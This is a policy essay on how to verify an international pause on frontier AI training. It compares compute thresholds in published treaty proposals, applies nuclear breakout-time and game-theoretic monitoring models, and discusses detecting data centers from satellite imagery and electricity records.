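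Chips and the buildings that house them are easier to watch. They take months or years to accumulate and sit on some state's territory, so a rival can usually detect a breach in time and tell who committed it. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) adds that computing power is measurable and that only a few companies have enough of it. But a limit on inputs is the worst kind at separating forbidden from permitted activity, because training and inference run on the same chips. A low cap on chips would stop much harmless work, while a high one would leave plenty of room for forbidden runs.

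The MIRI draft avoids this problem by limiting where chips may be rather than how many a state may own. Any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents must be in a declared facility that is open to inspection. Two servers with eight H100s each are exactly at the limit and need no monitoring, but adding a third in the same building creates a covered cluster. An undeclared covered cluster is a breach whatever its owner uses it for. For AI, a limit on training runs backed by a rule like this probably comes closest to meeting the five criteria.

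### Inspections and secrets

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorts ten ways of checking by how much the suspected state must cooperate. Some, such as satellite imagery, need little or no access, while others need that state's approval or rules about the hardware itself. Remote methods can do much of the checking for a rule about large sites, but a rule about training runs needs access to the computers themselves.

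That access lets each side make sure that the other is complying, but it can also expose weaknesses that an enemy could exploit. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that this tradeoff explains why arms control is so rare. A deal is feasible only where monitors can confirm compliance without learning too much else.

The MIRI draft would require states and AI developers to disclose a lot of sensitive information. Each state would have to submit a register giving the location, type, quantity and connections of the AI chips in every covered cluster. Scher and colleagues consider it an advantage that consolidated chips are easier to monitor and, if necessary, disable, but military planners in Beijing or Washington might use the same register to choose targets. For any training run above 10^22 FLOP, the developer would also have to give the agreement's technical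 body all its training code and supervised access to its data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. They could not take storage devices out of the building, but they would still leave with whatever they remembered of the material they had read.

Engineers may be able to reduce how much sensitive information these checks expose. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes taps that would record the traffic on a data center's network. The records would hold business secrets and customer data, so the design keeps them confidential and relies on checking random samples of records that the operator has committed to in advance. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that states could verify rules for data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort, partly by installing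 special-purpose hardware. A pause that began tomorrow would have to rely on cruder checks.

In a 2023 article, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argued that a technology is harder to control when outsiders can't easily tell its military uses from its civilian ones, and when it is deeply embedded in both the armed forces and the civilian economy. Monitors must look more closely if the uses look alike, and the more widespread the technology is, the more they will see that has nothing to do with the agreement. AI chips have both problems, since one data center might serve banks, hospitals and a defense ministry.

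Drafters can make forbidden activity easier to distinguish from permitted activity by restricting what can share a site. The START I treaty of 1991 barred long-range missiles from space-launch sites, where they would have been hard to tell from ordinary rockets. Scher and colleagues borrow the idea, but because operators commonly house AI chips with other computers, under their draft states need only "aim to avoid" doing so. A state that kept mixing them would not clearly be in breach.

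### Five published proposals

The published proposals differ mostly in how much they leave undecided. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) found that suggested thresholds for regulating a training run ranged from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a factor of ten thousand. The lowest came from a treaty that Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted in 2023 to cap computation globally. Scholefield and colleagues propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that names no figure and leaves the threshold to AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a Compute Pause Button that would build limits into chips, supply chains and licenses.

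The AI Futures Project's AI 2040: Plan A is a year-by-year scenario rather than a treaty. It would delay superintelligence to 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write it, explains the design in *Introducing Plan A*. The United States and China take joint control of the supply of new chips and track down existing ones. They then move nearly all the chips to licensed data centers, called "whitesites", which the other side may audit. Companies still train and sell models there, under a capability ceiling that both countries raise at the same time and rate. In the mid-2030s, the countries stop raising it at roughly the level of the best human minds, and models at that level spend years working on how to make more powerful ones safe.

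| Proposal | What starts the limit | What breaks it | Who may change it | What it leaves undefined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI agreement (Scher and colleagues) | Entry into force, with chip registers due within 120 days | Training above 10^24 FLOP; post-training above 10^23; an unapproved run above 10^22; an undeclared cluster above 16 H100-equivalents | The technical body, subject to an American or Chinese veto; its director-general alone for 30 days | When a half-trained model counts as "created"; when one run ends and the next begins |
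| Miotti and Wasil's compute cap | 60 days after the second ratification | Developing, possessing or using a system above 10^24 FLOP; leaving systems above 10^21 unregulated | A yearly conference reviews it; a future agency adjusts it | How to count training that does not use 32-bit numbers |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty (Scholefield and colleagues) | A finding by safety institutes that a model above the threshold poses unacceptable risk | Letting that model's development continue | The safety institutes | The threshold; "unacceptable risk" |
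| Compute Pause Button (Al Ramiah and colleagues) | A training run reaching the ceiling | Training past the ceiling | An expert panel, with regulators free to act quickly | Which capability tests should guide the panel |
| Plan A (*Introducing Plan A*) | Both states declaring their computing power and pausing new training | Training outside audited sites or above the shared ceiling | The two governments together | In Alexander's account, how to measure a model against the ceiling |

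Scher and colleagues' MIRI agreement and Miotti and Wasil's compute cap both set a limit at 10^24 FLOP. The MIRI agreement bans new training above the limit but lets people keep using older models. The compute cap also bans possessing and using systems above it. By Scher and colleagues' count, between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and anyone can download many of them. If read strictly, the compute cap would therefore put every party in breach on its first day.

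The two drafts also count operations differently. Miotti and Wasil define FLOP as operations on 32-bit numbers, but developers now do most of their training with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, which chips handle faster. A lawyer could therefore argue that a very large training run used almost no FLOP. The MIRI definition prevents this argument by counting either the operations in the developer's chosen format or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

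A developer could evade that draft's limit in a different way, by splitting training into several runs. The draft's definition of a training run covers pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but it has no rule for adding up successive runs on the same model. A developer could post-train a model with 9 × 10^22 FLOP, stop, and start again the next day under a new name. Inspectors would probably notice at a declared site, where any run above 10^22 FLOP needs their approval, but a cumulative limit for each model would be safer. The draft also lets the technical body approve larger runs for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars, so compliance would again depend partly on the developer's aims. The INF Treaty's exception for testing naval missiles from land caused similar trouble.

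In the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, the trigger is a judgment rather than a number. Scholefield and colleagues cite the British institute's statement that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe, and they note that an institute may be able to examine in depth only the models developed in its own country. Chinese officials would then judge Chinese models, and American officials would judge American ones. Each institute would have a reason to be lenient, because a finding of unacceptable risk would halt its own country's model and leave the rival's running. One partial remedy is to agree on a decisive test in advance. Scholefield and colleagues describe Luca Righetti's suggestion of a randomized trial to test whether people without expertise could make a biological weapon with a model's help.

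#### Who may move the line

Any fixed limit on computation permits more capable models over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a training run of 10^24 FLOP would produce a model as capable as one trained with 10^26 FLOP now. Progress can also come in jumps, as when the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the requirement about sevenfold. This is why the MIRI draft restricts some research as well as training, and why every proposal here lets somebody revise its limits.

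Whoever can lower a threshold can turn legal conduct into a breach. In the MIRI draft, the director-general of the technical body may lower a threshold at once if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the executive council approves it. The council starts with two members, the United States and China, and acts only by consensus. If an emergency cut halted a Chinese training run in March, China could withhold approval, let the cut expire in April and legally restart the run over American objections. This veto protects each state from a hostile ruling, and neither would probably sign without it, but it also makes lasting cuts to the thresholds hard to pass.

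Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that the panel lower the threshold when a model matches an earlier model's performance on a broad set of tests with less computation. If a developer needed only 3 × 10^23 FLOP for what used to take 10^24, the limit could fall in proportion. Capability tests are much better suited to revising the threshold than to serving as the trigger, because an imprecise result would shift a number that both sides had agreed to revise, and neither would have to accuse the other of anything.

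### Sixteen chips and four years

The MIRI draft's limits on clusters and on training runs are meant to work together. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, perform at most about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP per second at 16-bit precision. Suppose that a developer gets half of that, or 8 × 10^15. The time a run takes is its total computation divided by this speed:

10^22 ÷ (8 × 10^15) = 1.25 × 10^6 seconds, or about 14 days

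10^24 ÷ (8 × 10^15) = 1.25 × 10^8 seconds, or about four years

The owner of an unmonitored cluster could reach the reporting threshold in two weeks but would need four years to reach the threshold for the training ban. By then the chips would be old and the model probably uninteresting. Inspectors can therefore ignore clusters this small and watch the large sites that could do the same work in hours.

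The margin depends on the assumptions. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast, and get 7.3 days and two years. Ten such clusters working together over the internet could in theory finish in a tenth of the time. The draft treats chips "networked to perform workloads together" as a single cluster, so this would be a breach, but it would not be easy to see.

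The ban on post-training leaves a bigger gap. It starts at 10^23 FLOP, which sixteen H100s can reach in about 145 days with 16-bit numbers, or 72 with 8-bit ones. Someone could therefore download a powerful model and post-train it past the limit on unmonitored hardware in under five months. Scher and colleagues allow that the cluster limit might have to fall to eight H100-equivalents, but this would only double the time. Extending it to four years would require monitoring anyone with two H100s. The post-training ban will therefore depend more on whistleblowers and intelligence than the ban on large new runs will.

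Al Ramiah and colleagues mention, as examples from regulatory proposals, a cluster capacity of 10^20 FLOP per second (about 100,000 H100s) and a ceiling of 10^25 FLOP for a run. A treaty that combined these figures would give much less protection, because a cluster just under that capacity, running at half speed, could pass the ceiling in a little over two days.

Plan A accepts some hidden capacity. It estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Scher and colleagues object to this kind of reasoning because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share. If a country owned ten million H100-equivalents, 1.5% would be 150,000, enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP in under three weeks. Plan A relies on the legal projects staying far ahead of the secret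 one. The same hidden chips would matter more in a complete halt, because there would be no legal project to stay ahead.

### Starting the pause

In 1958 each side counted nuclear tests from the date that suited it. Stopping every covered run at the same hour removes that choice, although it still favors whoever has just finished a big run. Short notice would help, because a date announced six months ahead encourages developers to rush. But the two governments may not be able to stop equally fast. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that Plan A treats the American side as a single machine, when private companies own the laboratories and data centers, Congress controls legislation and money, and courts hear property claims. An entry trigger should therefore require that the companies have actually stopped, not just that a president has announced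 they will.

A baseline declaration lets the parties check each other's later conduct against it. If Washington finds a large cluster missing from China's list, it doesn't have to prove what the cluster is for. The MIRI draft allows 120 days for the register, with updates at least every 90 days after that. The training ban applies in the meantime, but a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents could finish four runs of 10^26 FLOP before the register was due. Scher and colleagues mention a tiered alternative, with data centers of more than 100,000 H100-equivalents declared within ten days and those of more than 10,000 in the following 30. They worry that this would give states more chances to hide chips. The tiered schedule is probably still better, since the largest sites are the most dangerous in the first weeks and the hardest to hide.

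Governments could also build up to a pause in stages. MIRI's *Summary* outlines a path that begins with domestic tracking of chips and a joint promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacking critical infrastructure. The next steps are secure channels between officials and advance notice of major training runs. Binding limits come only after the two countries have tested ways to verify them together. In *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, each country declares its computing infrastructure, then the whole world pauses new training, and long negotiations follow. MIRI's sequence lets inspectors practice before anything depends on them, but developers keep training in the meantime. Plan A halts training earlier, though Alexander says the monitoring equipment would take one or two years to get ready. Until then, the two sides could switch off some of the largest clusters, which is easy to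 check and reveals few secrets but prevents those clusters from serving customers.

Whichever order they choose, some training runs will be unfinished on the first day. The MIRI draft treats any further training of an AI "created" before entry into force as post-training, but it doesn't define "created". A run that has used 6 × 10^23 FLOP by that date may add at most 10^23 if the unfinished model already counts as created. If it doesn't, the run may continue to 10^24, adding four times as much. A different clause covers frontier runs that have already passed 10^24. A state that discovers a run above the limit must report and halt it, and the run may resume only with the technical body's approval.

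Halting a training run leaves the partly trained model saved on the developer's disks. If a 29-day run stops when it is 90% complete, the developer needs only about three more days of computing to finish the model, and the rival will know that. The parties could delete the saved copies, which developers would hate, or let both sides finish, which rewards whoever is ahead. Sealing the copies under joint guard is a reasonable compromise if inspectors can be confident that no other copies exist.

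## Deciding how early and how certain a finding must be

Negotiators have to decide how soon each side must be able to discover a breach and how strong the evidence must be. The first decision depends on how much computing a developer still needs to finish a halted model. If it needs only three more days, the rival government has almost no time to notice a restart and react, but if it needs two years, the rival can detect the restart more slowly and still respond. Requiring stronger evidence also delays discovery, so negotiators have to consider the two decisions together.

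### One year for Iran, two or three for AI

Breakout time is best known from the 2015 nuclear deal, in which Iran accepted limits on enriching uranium in return for sanctions relief. There it meant the time Iran would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Before an interim deal in 2013, that was two to three months, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020). American negotiators had instructions to raise it to one year and keep it there for a decade or more, according to Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020).

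They did so by limiting things that inspectors could weigh or count. Iran could keep 300 kilograms of uranium gas enriched to 3.67% and enrich with 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type. It previously had 12,000 kilograms, some enriched to nearly 20%, and 19,000 centrifuges. The enrichment level mattered a great deal because getting to 20% takes about 90% of the work of getting to weapons grade.

The one-year breakout time was a target for the negotiators, while the triggers were set in kilograms and centrifuges. A State Department official described breakout as "a useful metric to help quantify" American goals, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026). An AI pause should also separate its target from its triggers, because governments will rarely agree on a breakout time. In June 2020, estimates for Iran ranged from three to six months,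 partly because nobody outside the country knew how well its newer centrifuges worked.

The estimate also excluded secret sites, although American officials thought Iran was more likely to use those than declared ones. It measured capacity rather than intention. Iran's breakout time fell by half or more between early 2019 and mid-2020, while the State Department saw no decision to build a bomb. The estimate counted only the time needed to produce the uranium. Designing and building the weapon would have taken about another year, though Iran could have done that work while producing the uranium.

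Iran's one-year breakout time would not have lasted even if the nuclear deal had held. The limits were due to start expiring in January 2026, and the Institute for Science and International Security (2016) calculated that Iran's planned centrifuges would cut breakout to four months by the deal's thirteenth year. But the United States left the deal in 2018, Iran began exceeding the limits in 2019, and by May 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency put breakout at "probably less than one week". State Department officials thought that even a full return to the limits would not have restored the one-year breakout time, because Iran had learned to run better centrifuges. Similarly, a country that learned to train AI models more cheaply would keep that advantage even if it returned to a pause.

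In September 2026, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, an online proposal applied the same idea to an AI pause. It would hold models and chips at a level from which a skilled, well-funded team would need two to three years to reach gravely dangerous AI, meaning AI that could take over the work of improving itself or help people carry out biological attacks. The aim is to give slow institutions a year they can count on to react. The rest is a margin for error, because the true time might be only a third of the estimate.

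However, the same proposal estimates that fully self-improving AI is only one or two years away at the current pace. If so, freezing today's models would not be enough. Governments would also have to cut the supply of chips sharply or destroy their newest models, and the proposal leans toward destroying some. Destroying models would be a much greater sacrifice for the leading country than a halt, because it has the most to delete.

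Keeping a prohibited result even one year away requires a tight limit on chips. If the prohibited result is a training run of 10^26 FLOP, and developers again get 40% of their chips' peak speed, a state could have no more than about 7,900 H100-equivalents available for the run, or about 2,600 to keep it three years away. But *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) concludes that nobody can fully rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the larger size would be difficult to conceal. Even the smaller facility could finish the run in under a year. A cap on declared chips therefore can't guarantee the year by itself, and the parties also need a good chance of finding a hidden site.

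### A response window that shrinks

Breakout time describes what the cheater needs. The other side cares about its response window, the time in which it can still detect and answer a secret advance before the advance becomes decisive. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, works out how much monitoring a given window requires and whether two governments would pay for it. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, imagines a leading country and a follower six months behind it. Both agree to pause, and either may secretly carry on. Each country scores the outcomes like this:

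| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| It pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| It advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Each country's score combines the chance of avoiding a catastrophe, the value of surviving, the value of strategic control and the cost of development. If both pause, each has a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe. Survival is worth 1, half of the control is worth 2, and the cost is 0.2, so the score is 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5. In a race, the chance of survival falls to 60% and the cost rises to 0.8, so the score is 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0. Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing whatever its rival does, so both race and get 1.0 even though both would prefer the 2.5 from pausing together.

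Monitoring turns cheating into a gamble. If the rival finds out in time, it resumes development and the cheater gets only the racing score of 1.0. Otherwise the cheater gets 3.2. With a probability p of discovery in time, cheating is worth exactly as much as complying when

1.0 × p + 3.2 × (1 − p) = 2.5

which gives p ≈ 32%. A one-in-three chance of discovery is enough to deter, because the cheater has a good deal to lose and fairly little to gain.

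Gan measures monitoring as m, the average number of findings per month that a secret advance would produce. The chance of at least one finding within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). Setting it to 32% gives mw ≈ 0.383, a number that measures how tempting a breakout is. The rule is therefore

m ≥ 0.383 ÷ w

With a 12-month window, the countries need about 0.032 findings per month to deter cheating. At that rate, a cheater would go unnoticed for an average of 31 months.

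There is also an upper limit on m. In Gan's example, monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27 × m, while pausing instead of racing raises it by only 1.5. A country will therefore refuse any m above 1.5 ÷ 27, or about 0.056. The two limits meet at a window of 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. With less time than that, monitoring strong enough to deter would reduce a country's payoff by more than pausing adds.

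The follower's window starts out much longer than this. The follower is six months behind but needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, because 81% of its progress at first comes from ideas spreading from the leader, and that source runs out as the gap closes. But in Gan's scenario each country's computing power doubles every six months, even during the pause, so a follower that cheats later has more chips and catches up faster.

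| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Findings per month needed to deter | Score for pausing after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Racing scores 1.0, so by the end of the second year both countries would rather race than continue the pause. The catch-up time passes the critical window at month 18.9, and after that neither country supports the pause voluntarily, even though the gap between their best models has not changed.

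A fixed deadline for detection goes out of date. Suppose the parties set up a system that reliably finds cheating within a year, which is fast enough on the first day of the pause. If the follower cheats at month 12 and the system catches it ten months later, the system has met its standard, but the follower overtook the leader more than a month before that.

#### What the date depends on

Gan writes that no evidence guides the values given to survival and control, so month 18.9 is not a forecast. The date is also sensitive to other inputs. Halving the cost of monitoring moves it to month 31.8, while doubling the cost means the pause can't begin. If a country needs two months to restart after a finding, the date falls to month 10.9. A follower with as many chips as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, too quickly for any pause at the baseline cost. The 12-month window for a secret advance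 by the leader is an assumption, and if that window also shrinks as chips accumulate, the date can fall to month 12.4.

Two other assumptions are harder to express as a number. The first is that the follower's passing of the frozen frontier is decisive in itself, although in Gan's simulation a leader that waited out the full 36 months would still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The second is that the risks behind the scores are milder than those in the scenario Gan borrows, where a race ends in catastrophe 80% of the time. With that figure, the leader would at first prefer not to respond to a breakout, so no amount of monitoring would deter one. The pause would have support only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

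The model's finding that the window shrinks deserves more trust than the date it gives. The window shrinks in the model because chips accumulate, so a pause that also froze chip stocks would keep it from shrinking further. That is a good reason to pair a limit on training with a limit on chips.

Deterrence requires little detection. At Gan's minimum, an attempted breakout would still succeed 68% of the time. A government that thinks a breakout could be catastrophic may want a 90% chance of catching it within 12 months. By the same formula, that takes 0.19 findings per month, over three times the rate either country in the example would pay for.

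### How much a signal proves

In Gan's model every finding is true. Real evidence is seldom like that, and two separate quantities determine how much it should worry a government. The first is the prior, the probability it gave to cheating before the evidence arrived. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the signal is if the rival is cheating than if it is complying. Bayes' rule combines them:

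odds after the signal = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose, for illustration, that Washington sees a 5% chance that China is running a secret training project. Satellite images then show new cooling equipment at a factory that has no obvious need for it. Images would show such equipment in 40% of months if China were cheating and in 10% if it were complying, so the likelihood ratio is 4. The prior of 5% is odds of 1 to 19, and multiplying by 4 gives odds of 4 to 19, or a probability of about 17%.

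In 1,000 situations like this one, the rival is cheating in 50, and the signal appears in 20 of those. It is complying in the other 950, and the signal appears in 95 of those. So the rival is cheating in only 20 of the 115 situations where the signal appears. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) gives a similar example from software that detects AI-written essays. A detector that wrongly flags only 5% of human essays can still be wrong about most of the essays it flags if few students used AI. In the paper's example, AI wrote only about 16% of the flagged essays.

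Further evidence raises the probability of cheating quickly if it is independent. A second signal of the same strength raises the odds to 16:19, or 46%, and a third raises them to 64:19, or 77%. Two honest governments can still disagree if they start from different priors. After the same three signals, an ally that began at 1% would put the probability at 39%, while a defense ministry that began at 20% would put it at 94%. The terms of a pause can't usefully make "a 75% probability of cheating" a trigger, since each side would supply its own prior, but they can list in advance the kinds of evidence that count.

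Gan's scores roughly suggest how sure a government should be before it resumes training, although this goes beyond the model. If it resumes against a rival that was complying, both end up racing and it loses 1.5. If it keeps waiting while a rival is cheating, it loses 0.4 compared with racing. So resuming is worthwhile only if the probability of cheating is above 1.5 ÷ 1.9, or 79%, and even three independent signals are not quite enough. If waiting lost as much as resuming by mistake, the threshold would be 50%. Asking the rival for an explanation risks very little, so a 17% probability is more than enough to justify it.

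#### What waiting for certainty costs

Requiring several signals protects a complying state, but it also gives a cheating one more time. Imagine a rule under which one, two or three independent sources must all raise an alarm in the same month, with the 40% and 10% rates from before:

| Sources that must agree | Suspicion afterward, from a 5% prior | Chance that a complying state sets it off within a year | Average time to catch a cheating state |
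|---|---|---|---|
| One | 17% | 72% | 2.5 months |
| Two | 46% | 11% | 6.3 months |
| Three | 77% | 1% | 15.6 months |

If a single alarm counted as a breach, the pause would probably collapse in its first year even if both sides complied. Waiting for three alarms would take longer than Gan's 12-month window. On these numbers, two sources are about right for opening a formal inquiry, which could gather better evidence than outside observers can. Better sources would make the choice easier. Of the two rates, the false-alarm rate is the more important to improve first, because it determines how often innocent conduct causes a crisis.

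A lack of alarms is also weak evidence. With monitoring at Gan's minimum for the first year, a cheating follower would go undetected for all 12 months 68% of the time. A government that initially put the chance of cheating at 5% should lower it only to about 3.5% after a year without alarms. If it was worried before, it will still be worried, much as the CIA was in September 1961.

#### Signals that share a cause

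Multiplying like this assumes that the signals are independent, meaning that once we know whether the rival is cheating, seeing one signal doesn't help us predict another. Often they aren't independent. If two intelligence reports come from the same informant, the second adds nothing and suspicion stays at 17%.

Partial overlap is more common. A heat signature and a rise in electricity use may follow the arrival of cooling equipment at the factory. A secret training cluster would cause both, but so would a legal expansion of the factory. If, once the cooling equipment has appeared, each further signal follows 90% of the time when the state is cheating and 60% of the time when it is complying, each multiplies the odds of cheating by only 1.5. Two signals then bring the probability of cheating to 24% and three bring it to 32%. An analyst who treated the three as independent would report 77%.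 The unexplained seismic signals from Soviet territory during the test moratorium had the same weakness, because if earthquakes could explain all of them, a hundred signals were little stronger evidence than ten.

The remedy is to collect evidence that would go wrong for different reasons. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* includes human sources, analysis of power grids and searches for underground construction, and notes that some methods may not distinguish a data center from other underground construction. An engineer who has worked inside the facility can be mistaken or lying, but not because they confused a data center with another kind of building. Instruments should also differ in how they can fail. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes AI chips that would sign certificates of the work they had done. Each chip would report on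 itself, so one security flaw could allow thousands of certificates to be falsified at once. Separate network taps and power sensors would at least have to fail in a different way.

### What counts as adequate

The United States has had an official standard for how good verification must be. Paul Nitze, President Reagan's special adviser on arms control, explained it in a December 1987 speech filed with the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988). If the Soviets exceeded a treaty's limits in a militarily significant way, the United States wanted "to detect such violations in time to respond as necessary". During the later START negotiations, Secretary of State James Baker added that the United States should also detect patterns of marginal violations that posed no immediate risk, according to Ford's *FMCT Verification* (2009).

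The standard does not require certainty, and Nitze admitted that the Soviets might be able to hide an INF missile. But they couldn't test hidden missiles, train crews or maintain bases for them without being noticed. Without testing, trained crews and bases, he argued, the missiles would not amount to a significant force.

That argument transfers badly to AI. A hidden cluster can train a model without leaving the building that conceals it, and the finished model fits on a few storage drives. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* therefore asks for warning before a state has gained any meaningful unauthorized advantage, which is stricter than Nitze's test. How strict it is in practice depends on the kind of pause. Ford, a former American arms control official, observed that thirty secret warheads would not transform the position of a country that already had a few hundred,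 but that a single one would matter enormously in a disarmed world. By the same reasoning, a small violation would matter more under a total halt on frontier training than under Plan A, which allows some projects.

Cold War critics disputed the idea that some violations were too small to matter. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* argued that Soviet violations had often been militarily significant, and gave the SS-25 missile as an example. The word "significant" is vague enough to allow such disputes, and governments have taken advantage of that. The Bush administration concluded that nobody could effectively verify a ban on producing material for nuclear weapons. The Obama administration then accepted negotiations that required effective verification, although the physics had not changed. When Ford wrote, it had not explained where the Bush administration had gone wrong.

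In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) builds on the work of Nancy Gallagher, a historian of the politics of nuclear verification, to argue that what counts as adequate verification is always a political settlement. In early 1963, Khrushchev was offering three on-site inspections a year under a comprehensive test ban, and Washington wanted seven. Both numbers were judgments about how much doubt a government could accept, not seismological calculations. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspections. Technical facts still limit the choice, since instruments have detection limits and evasion takes resources. But opponents of a ban could stress the most generous assumptions about how well a large cavity would muffle an explosion, while supporters stressed how hard that would be to do.

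In the United States, a verification standard that satisfies the president's advisers may still fail to win the Senate's support for ratification. The Congressional Research Service (1982) concluded from the debate over the SALT II treaty that adequate verification was crucial for political as well as security reasons.

Daley also argues that better monitoring can make agreement harder. Software that detects a forbidden training run can also extract other information from the permitted data. A series of routine compliance reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computers are, and the rival can store the reports and study them later with better AI. The inspected state fears this and shares less, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Domestic opponents in the other country use that doubt to demand a higher standard. Meeting it requires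 more access, which increases the fear of spying. The United States and the Soviet Union had a simpler version of this dispute early in the Cold War. According to SIPRI, a Stockholm peace research institute, the Americans thought promises were empty without control, while the Soviets regarded inspection without disarmament as espionage.

Gan's model can't show this effect because it counts only the money spent on monitoring, but the value of lost secrets is easy to add. Suppose that new sensors halve the cost of monitoring from 27 to 13.5 per unit, but each unit now exposes secrets worth 20. The total cost per unit rises to 33.5, which lengthens the critical window from 6.89 months to about 8.6. The pause would then lose its support at around month 12 instead of month 18.9. If the secrets were worth only 5, the total would be 18.5 and the pause would last beyond month 18.9. Daley's claim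 therefore holds for only some technologies, and negotiators should assess the secrets a sensor would expose as carefully as its ability to detect violations.

Daley similarly suggests that monitoring should separate information about compliance from all other information, and that the inspected state should be able to check what leaves the site. Daley concedes that nobody has shown this can work against a hostile government. Daley also suggests that the two sides test the systems together before their positions become fixed. Scientists did this for the nuclear test ban, but it took them two decades, and AI negotiators would need much shorter rounds.

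Joint tests would let the parties write into the agreement how reliable and how fast detection must be. A clause might require a 70% chance of discovering an undeclared run of 10^25 FLOP within four months, with a review every six months as chips and training methods improve. Those figures would be a compromise, like any number of inspections between three and seven. But a senator or Politburo member who wanted to reject the pause as unverifiable would then have to say which figure was too lax.

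## Reading data-center construction and electricity use

A government can start its search for a forbidden training run by looking for large data centers. A data center big enough to train a frontier model can cover dozens of football fields and draw as much power as a city, so analysts can follow its construction in satellite images and estimate how many chips it could hold. They can't see what the chips are doing, so only some rules about construction are worth writing.

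### From cleared land to spinning fans

Builders of large data centers usually clear the site, lay foundations, raise a steel frame, add a roof and walls, and then install the cooling and electrical equipment, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Until that last step, the building could be mistaken for a warehouse. *Methodology*, by the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI, lists three features that together distinguish an AI data center: cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and a substation. But Chinese substations are often indoors, with only the cables visible.

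Land clearing gives the longest warning. The gigawatt-scale sites Epoch AI tracks take between just over a year and about 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to operation, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). A finished roof gives much less warning. Epoch AI assumes that installing racks and networks then takes another 150 days, or longer if no cooling or power equipment has appeared by then.

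These intervals vary a lot, even on one campus. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia where builders began clearing land in October 2023. By February 2025 one building was structurally complete, and satellite images from June showed its cooling fans turning. (Satellites record each color at a slightly different moment, so moving blades leave colored fringes.) Another building was also complete that February except for several cooling towers. Its cooling equipment was in place by March 2026, and it appeared to be fully running in May. A finished shell is therefore a poor guide to when the chips will start, and cooling equipment is a better one.

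Reusing an old building removes most of the warning that construction would give. The American company xAI took 122 days to turn a former Electrolux factory in Memphis into its Colossus data center, according to BOND's *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A state that did the same in secret would not need to clear land or build a roof. A monitoring system that needed four months to find a new site might find this one only as training began.

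Companies' announcements are less reliable than images. Khazna, which is building a data center in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, said in April 2025 that its steel structures were complete. The Federation of American Scientists found that the foundations were still unfinished that month and that the steel was only nearing completion in August. If a pause let each state finish the sites it had already started, governments would be tempted to exaggerate their progress too, and dated images would be the best check on them.

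### Heat, exhaust and electricity

A running site gives off heat that satellites can image. Lagonsin (2026), in *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas*, describes a thermal image with 3.5-meter resolution that shows warm cooling systems, transformers and electrical yards at a bitcoin mine. An AI data center would warm the same kinds of equipment, so the heat shows that computers are working but not what kind of work they do. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests looking for buildings that stay at nearly the same temperature all day, but says satellites probably can't distinguish AI data centers from other data centers.

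Some sites burn gas to make their own electricity, and satellites can measure the exhaust. Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, studied the power plant of Colossus 2, a newer and larger site in Memphis. They first detected its plume in December 2025, at 530 ± 220 kilograms of nitrogen oxides per hour. After February 2026, emissions averaged 870 ± 165 kilograms per hour, about 19 times the rate implied by the plant's permit for turbines with exhaust controls. They could not have detected a plume at the permitted level, so a cheating state could defeat this method by cleaning its exhaust properly or by using the grid.

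Electricity records would be more direct, but the utility or the host state has to hand them over. They are also ambiguous, because bitcoin mines, cold stores and telephone exchanges draw steady power around the clock too. A drop in use does not prove that training has stopped, because idle time and maintenance also reduce it. Epoch AI estimates that, for these reasons, the large AI sites it covers draw an average of 60–80% of their capacity.

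### How accurate the estimates are

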